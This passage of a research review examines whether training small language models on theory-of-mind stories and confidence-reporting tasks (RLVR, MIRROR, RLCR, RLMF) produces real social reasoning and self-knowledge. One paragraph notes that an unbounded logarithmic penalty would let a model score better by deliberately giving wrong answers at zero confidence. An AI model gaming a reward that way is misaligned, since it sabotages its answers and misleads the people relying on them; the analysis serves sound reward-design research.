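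The trained model also stayed fairly accurate when Zhong and colleagues made small changes to the stories that reverse the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". The RLVR model's accuracy fell from 89.1 to 81.2 per cent, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 83.1 to 66.0. Out of 100 stories, the RLVR model would get about 89 originals right and 19 altered versions wrong. Even if all 19 failures were on stories it had originally got right, it would still have solved both versions of 70 stories, or 79 per cent of those 89. A model that ignored the characters' wishes out of habit couldn't do this, because it would give the same answer to both versions. Another copy, trained only on first-order questions, scored 74.3 per cent on second-order ones, compared with 45.7 before training. This time the second-order score stayed well below the first-order score of 95 per cent, as we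 would expect if the model were working through the beliefs.

Transfer to other datasets was more modest:

| Test | Before (%) | After RLVR on OpenToM (%) | After fine-tuning on OpenToM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO | 67.5 | 70.4 | 56.8 |
| ExploreToM | 62.0 | 71.0 | 63.5 |

The gain on ExploreToM is larger but hard to interpret, because Zhong and colleagues had flagged that dataset for shortcuts. ToMATO is the better test of theory of mind because it passed the audit and its questions about conversations cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The gain on ToMATO was only 2.9 points. All these results are averages over three training runs, so luck in training is a less likely explanation. But general competence could also have produced the gain. To rule that out, Zhong and colleagues would have to show that scores rose less on similar conversations with questions about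 things other than mental states.

An audit can also miss shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues estimate that a language model finds about 80 per cent of the simple ones, and a rule that beats guessing by 15 points would pass the audit. OpenToM therefore has no known shortcut, but it may have undiscovered ones. With that reservation, these experiments soften Sarangi and Salam's conclusion, because small models trained by RLVR on better stories do learn something that works on altered stories and carries over slightly to a different kind of task.

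### From stories to behaviour

In most of these training tasks, the model answers questions about a story that is already over. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness that resembles Riemer and colleagues' gap between prediction and action. A model may correctly infer what a character believes but fail to use this when it predicts what the character will do. The paper describes training Qwen2.5 and Llama3 models to write short if-then rules that connect what a person perceives with how the person acts. For Anna's story, a rule might be that if someone doesn't see an object move, she will look for it in its old place.

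On four theory-of-mind benchmarks, this training did better than prompting, supervised fine-tuning and ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters also improved GPT-4o-mini's performance. The rules therefore transferred between models, but a rule can help a second model with the same kind of story without helping either model in a conversation. The rules also concern what a character in the story will do, whereas Riemer and colleagues ask whether the model changes its own behavior.

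These results don't settle what training would do for a frontier model, because Lu and colleagues, Sarangi and Salam, and Zhong and colleagues all trained models with at most 7 billion parameters. De Haan and colleagues tested stronger commercial models, which handled most altered stories, but their comparison of Claude with and without reasoning shows the effect of reasoning before answering, not of training on theory-of-mind tasks. To measure the effect of training, a developer could train one copy of a large model on audited stories and another on similar stories without questions about beliefs, then have both explain a price change to callers who differ in what they have already heard. If the first copy adapted better to what each caller knew, that would be much stronger evidence than another high score on Hi-ToM that the training produces theory of mind.

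## Does training on metacognition tasks produce self-knowledge?

Metacognition is about what one knows oneself, rather than what other people know, as in theory of mind. Psychologists divide it into monitoring, which is judging one's own knowledge and performance, and control, which is acting on that judgement. Suppose a pharmacist asks a model for the highest safe dose of a drug. The model is monitoring if it estimates that its answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and it is exercising control if it then looks the dose up instead of answering from memory. It can fail at monitoring by rating a wrong dose as certain to be right, or at control by rating its answer at 40 per cent and giving it anyway.

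Researchers mostly measure monitoring by calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. But a model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right and always states 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30 wrong answers. Sensitivity is a different property, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 99 per cent for every right answer and 98 per cent for every wrong one has perfect sensitivity, but its calibration is terrible if it is often wrong.

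In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of "metacognition" for language models. Some researchers use the word for confidence judgements, others for reviewing and correcting an answer, and others for changing strategy when a task changes. The survey also cites a comparison in which two measures of sensitivity ranked the models in exactly opposite orders. One of the measures adjusts for how well a model does the task itself.

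### Different tests under one label

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 16 models with 3 to 671 billion parameters on a benchmark that divides metacognition into four levels.

| Level | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Judge its chance of answering a single question correctly |
| 1 | Apply what it knows about its skill in one field to a task that needs that skill without naming it |
| 2 | Predict its success on a task that combines two fields |
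| 3 | Act on its self-knowledge, for example by handing over a task it would fail |

The first three levels concern monitoring and the last concerns control, so a single "metacognition" score could hide large differences between the two. The models did badly at level 2. On 112 tasks that each combined two fields, every model's confidence averaged above 73 per cent, but its accuracy was below 54 per cent.

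Wang also tested the models in five ways. In one, the model bets between 1 and 10 points on its answer. In three others, it may skip the question, choose between an easy and a hard question, or call on a tool or a human expert. In the last, it answers the question, and a program looks for signs of uncertainty such as hedging words. If these methods measured the same self-knowledge, their results should agree about which questions a model finds hard. For the eight models with enough data, the average correlation between methods ranged from −.06 to .36, and for seven of the eight it was below .17. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, that is very poor convergence for tests that have the same label and use the same questions.

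We should expect some disagreement, because the length of an answer may be a poor sign of doubt. But the betting and skipping methods should agree completely if a model estimates its chance of success accurately and maximises its average score. A bet gains the points staked if the answer is right and loses them if it is wrong, so the best bet is 10 when the chance of success is above 50 per cent and 1 when it is below. With skipping, a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a skip always earns 1. If the chance of success is p, answering earns 4p − 1 points on average, which is more than a skip earns only when p is above 50 per cent. Wang reports the average over all ten pairs of methods, which doesn't show how well these two agreed.

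The benchmark's own measure of monitoring, the MIRROR gap, has a more serious flaw. The gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers freely, so it can't be negative, and neither accuracy depends on how confident the model was. Wang is therefore wrong to treat a positive gap in all 16 models as a sign of universal overconfidence. All the models were more accurate when they bet, but this is an effect of the format and incentive, not a measure of self-knowledge.

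#### Knowing a weakness and acting on it

The experiment on control doesn't depend on that measure. Each task had two parts from different fields, and Wang counted how often a model attempted a part from one of its weak fields and got it wrong. This happened in 60.0 per cent of cases when the model had no information about its record, and 60.5 per cent when it received its scores by field. With an added instruction to act on the scores, the rate was 51.4 per cent. It fell to 14.3 per cent when a separate program used the scores to decide which parts to take away from the model.

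Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control. The first three figures partly support this, because models given their scores still went ahead and failed about as often as before. But the instruction helped, so the purpose of the scores may have been unclear to some models. The large final drop is less informative because parts that go to someone else don't count as failures. A program that reassigned every part from a weak field would bring the failure rate to zero regardless of the model's self-knowledge.

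### Does a model know its own strengths?

A model might predict its failures quite well just by recognising questions that are hard for everyone. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate this ability from a model's knowledge of its own particular strengths. They tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks of factual knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before each question, they asked the model to predict, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly. For example, SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia passages, so they removed the passage and asked whether the model could answer without it.

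Moran and Whiting then ran a factor analysis of these yes-or-no replies. On SQuAD, a single factor accounted for about 55 per cent of the variance in confidence. The models mostly agreed about which questions were harder but differed in how hard a question had to be before they said no. The pattern was weaker for the other tests of knowledge and law. For mathematics and programming, the data violated the method's assumptions, so they treat those results as exploratory.

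Even the shared sense of difficulty only roughly matched how hard the questions were for the models as a group. On SQuAD, the correlation was .59, and it fell to .23 when Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed.

#### Comparing two models at a time

The more direct test checks whether differences in two models' confidence match differences in their results. Suppose model A predicts that it can answer a question about Roman history but not one about chemistry, and model B predicts the opposite. If A gets only the history question right and B only the chemistry question, their predictions show self-knowledge. If both get the history question right and the chemistry question wrong, A's predictions match B's results as well as its own.

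Moran and Whiting measured this with a rank correlation across all the questions in a benchmark. The average correlation between pairs of models was .037 on SQuAD, .025 on OmniMath (olympiad problems) and .072 on MATH (competition problems).

Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge. If B always says it can't answer, the difference between the models is just A's own record of right and wrong answers, and A will score well by predicting which questions are hard for everyone. Moran and Whiting therefore looked at pairs with similar accuracy, and the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

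They also asked one or two models per benchmark the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes replies to predict right answers. The average reply across all the models was a better predictor in six of seven cases. For GPT-4o on MATH, the AUC was .74 for the group average and .63 for its own replies. But averaging over many models also cancels out individual errors, so the group average could predict better even if each model had a little private knowledge. The comparison of matched pairs is therefore better evidence.

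#### Solving the problem to find out

The exception on MATH came almost entirely from pairs in which one model had training in step-by-step reasoning and the other didn't. The median correlation for these pairs was .129, while pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant relationship. Moran and Whiting read the replies and found that reasoning models often solved the problem before reporting whether they could solve it.

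This undermines the test because the researchers wanted to know whether a model can judge its abilities without using them. When a model finishes a solution and then replies "yes", its reply reflects that solution, and it could reply equally well without any information about whether it is generally better at geometry or algebra. Whether this matters depends on how the confidence is used. A doctor reading a finished answer benefits from a check of that answer, but a company that wants to send each question to the cheapest model able to answer it gains little if every model has to solve the question before accepting or declining it.

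Because the signal is missing in pairs of reasoning models, Moran and Whiting infer that these models compute and don't introspect. That inference is weaker, because a model that had tried a problem should still know more about its own attempt than about another model's. The signal may be missing because two strong models rarely disagreed about a problem, which would leave few cases to compare. A cleaner test would limit the reply to a single word, with no room to work through the problem.

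All these results come from models as their developers released them, so they don't show what a model could learn if someone trained it to judge itself.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine or arithmetic, and the training used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The prediction came from a probe, a simple formula that turns the network's internal state into a number between 0 and 1. They trained the probe together with a small set of added weights, then tested both on topics left out of the training.

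The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was .04 before training and .73 after. Part of this rise may come from the change of method, since the first figure uses numbers the models wrote and the second uses the probe. The trained network also can no longer answer questions, so it predicts the results of the model as it was before training.

#### Accuracy and consistency

To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with two properties of the original model's answers. If the model gives option i the probability pᵢ, and there are M options, then

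accuracy = p(correct option)

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random. Here are three questions with four options each:

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | .97 | .88 |
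| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | .01 | .88 |
| 25% on every option | .25 | 0 |

In the second row, the entropy of .168 divided by log 4 (1.386) is .121, so the consistency is .88. The model almost always gives the same wrong answer to this question. A confidence score that follows consistency would be as high for this question as for the first.

On the left-out topics in science and medicine, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on medicine, its confidence correlated .94 with consistency and .81 with accuracy. The model was far too confident on many questions that it nearly always got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On arithmetic, where the left-out topic closely resembled the training topics, the same model's confidence correlated .84 with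 consistency and .99 with accuracy.

When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence again followed consistency. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency and the less closely it matched accuracy. The models' confidence also began to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

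The training target was accuracy in every case, but the models partly learned which kinds of question they tend to get right. A developer who tested them only on similar questions would conclude that they had learned to recognise their errors. Yax and colleagues compare what the models learned about kinds of question to third-person knowledge, since an outside observer could learn the same thing from examples. They compare consistency to first-person knowledge because it is a property of the model's own state and available for any question. Consistency, the signal that transfers, is therefore arguably better described as self-knowledge, though it can't reveal errors that the model makes consistently. People may have the same limitation. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw reflected the consistency of their judgements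 more than the accuracy.

Despite the failure to transfer, a correlation of .81 with accuracy is useful, and consistency is a good guide to correctness on questions a model usually gets right. But the experiment doesn't answer Moran and Whiting's question of whether the confidence is specific to the model. Yax and colleagues could check this by comparing each model's trained confidence with the accuracy of the other nine. If it predicted their accuracy as well as the model's own, the models would have learned which questions are hard rather than what they themselves know. A 2025 study by Binder and colleagues, which Moran and Whiting cite, gives some reason for optimism because its fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers did.

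Training can also change how a model expresses confidence without making it any better at spotting its errors. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports supervised training that widened the gap between confidence in right and wrong answers but brought no measurable gain in sensitivity. For example, a model that used to state 60 per cent confidence in likely answers and 50 in unlikely ones can learn to state 90 and 30 without getting any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The confidence intervals were wide, however, so the study may have missed a moderate gain or loss.

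### Rewards for accurate confidence

Ordinary RLVR gives a model no reason to be careful about confidence. A wrong answer earns nothing, and so does "I don't know", so a guess can only help. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a different reward called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

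R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with a confidence of .9 earns 1 − .01 = .99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −.81.

Suppose the model's answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 1, its average score is .6 × 1 − .4 × 1 = .20. If it states .6, its average score is .6 × .84 − .4 × .36 = .36, the highest possible for this answer. In general, when an answer has probability p of being right, stating p gives the highest average score, which is p². The model can therefore raise its score both by stating its confidence accurately and by becoming more likely to answer correctly.

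*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reference work, explains why the penalty needs an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty would also give a model its best expected score on any given answer when it reports its true confidence, but that penalty has no limit. At a 50 per cent chance of success, an honest model would score .5 − .69 = −.19 on average, while a model that gave a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. Under the Brier score, the honest model averages .25 and so does better than the deliberately wrong one.

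The reward also encourages sensitivity. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always states .7 earns .49 on average. If it instead states .95 for half of its answers and .45 for the other half, and is right at those rates, it earns .55. But it would earn the same increase by recognising questions that are hard for every model, so the reward doesn't specifically favour a model's knowledge of its own strengths.

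Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it substantially on the training tasks and on others, with little or no loss of accuracy. RLCR also did better than separate classifiers trained to assign confidence afterwards. These results look more favourable than those of Yax and colleagues, but the tasks differ. In RLCR, the model states its confidence after working on the question, so it can use signs of trouble in its own reasoning. Moran and Whiting found such signs using a simple program that counted features, such as hedging words, in a model's reasoning about its confidence. On three of their six benchmarks, the program predicted success better than the model's own yes-or-no replies. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on a similar idea, combining the RLCR reward with confidence that the model states about both its reasoning and its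 answer.

Better calibration on new tasks is real transfer, but it doesn't show which signal transferred. A model that learned to report its consistency would also be better calibrated than one that always claimed to be certain. Researchers could find out by testing an RLCR-trained model on questions it reliably gets wrong. If Yax and colleagues' result also holds for reinforcement learning, the model's confidence should stay high on unfamiliar topics.

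### Rewards for faithful confidence

The next method deliberately targets consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the survey, calls a model's stated confidence faithful if it matches the model's intrinsic confidence. The paper estimates intrinsic confidence by sampling several answers and checking how much they agree. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 of 20 attempts, it is faithful if it states about 95 per cent confidence, even though the capital is Canberra.

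Their method, RLMF, starts from a reward for faithfulness, with smaller parts for correctness, ordinary calibration and format. The model writes an answer and puts a confidence on each sentence. The researchers then compute F, the share of sentences whose confidence is close to the intrinsic one, and separately ask the model to predict this share. With P for the prediction, the quality of the self-judgement is

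Z = 1 − (P − F)²

If an answer is more faithful than its group's average, they multiply that part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose three of an answer's four sentences have faithful confidence, so F is .75, and the advantage is .20. A prediction of .95 gives Z = .96 and raises the advantage to .39. A prediction of .25 is much less accurate, but it gives Z = .75 and still raises the advantage to .35.

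They trained models from two families on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA and tested them on ten datasets. The table shows results for the two largest models. "RL" is the same training without the factor 1 + Z. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1. The Brier score compares intrinsic confidence with correctness, and lower is better.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness on PopQA | Average faithfulness | Accuracy (%) | Brier score |
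|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | None | .60 | .60 | 31 | .33 |
| Llama3.1-8B | RL | .82 | .77 | 40 | .20 |
| Llama3.1-8B | RLMF | .85 | .84 | 41 | .26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | .53 | .54 | 55 | .31 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL | .75 | .51 | 59 | .26 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLMF | .85 | .83 | 57 | .19 |

This is some of the best evidence of transfer from any training labelled as metacognition. The gains extended to mathematics problems and other tasks unlike PopQA, and they were nearly as large when Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics, hallucination detection or unanswerable questions instead. Both models became more faithful than GPT-5 (.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (.70), although those models were given a special prompt and were far more accurate. The headline gain of 63 per cent over ordinary reinforcement learning is for Qwen, compared with 9 per cent for Llama. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved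 Qwen on PopQA but not on average across the ten datasets.

It is less clear that the model's judgement of itself caused the improvement. A model that always predicted .5 would have a Z of at least .75, because its prediction could never be more than .5 away from the truth. The factor 1 + Z would then lie between 1.75 and 2 for every answer. The method therefore mainly adds a near doubling of the reward for above-average faithfulness, and the quality of the prediction changes that reward only slightly. The comparison in the table doesn't separate the effect of the larger reward from the effect of the prediction. A run that multiplied by a constant, or by values of Z shuffled between answers, would separate them, much as a run with random rewards does for RLVR.

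Liu and colleagues also report that the models' self-judgements improved during training, but this could be a side effect of the models' confidences becoming more faithful. A model that always predicts that its confidences are faithful would then be right more often, without having learned to tell good answers from bad ones. The researchers note that better self-assessment on a task isn't the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

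### Which kind of self-knowledge does each reward train?

The methods pursue targets that are easy to confuse because all of them produce a number called confidence.

| Target | What the number should match | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidence | How likely the answer is to be right | RLCR |
| Faithful confidence | How consistently the model gives that answer | RLMF, mainly |
| Knowledge of one's own strengths | Where this model does better or worse than others | Neither directly |

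The first two targets coincide when a model's consistent answers are right, but they conflict in a case like Sydney, where an accurate model should have almost no confidence in the answer and a faithful one should state 95 per cent. The results for Llama show that the two can also diverge in training. Compared with RL, RLMF made the model more faithful (.84 against .77), but its intrinsic confidence predicted correctness less well, with a Brier score of .26 against .20. Users will normally read "95 per cent" as the chance that the answer is right, so the training could make the stated number more faithful while it still misleads them.

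Training data can also substitute consistency for correctness. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a task that asks a model which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly, but the solution stored for training is the question with the higher consistency score. A model that correctly recognised one of its own consistent errors would lose marks.

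Faithful confidence is still self-knowledge in a modest sense, because it describes how the model itself tends to answer. Knowledge of a model's particular strengths needs a different test, since the RLCR and RLMF rewards can both rise when a model gets better at judging how hard a question is for models in general. Moran and Whiting's comparison of matched pairs would work. If either kind of training taught a model about its own strengths, the model's confidence should predict its own results better than it predicts the results of an equally accurate model. The model should also state its confidence before it has a chance to solve the problem, rather than after answering.

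None of these rewards trains control. RLCR rewards an answer and a stated confidence, and RLMF rewards answers with a confidence on each sentence, but neither rewards the model for looking something up or handing a question to a person. Training control may be possible, since Wang cites research by Schmied and colleagues in which reinforcement learning partly closed the gap between what models know and what they do. The version of MIRROR that allows skipping would be a simple test for a model trained on confidence alone. If the model states 30 per cent confidence and still answers when skipping would score higher, it has learned to report its uncertainty without learning to act on it.
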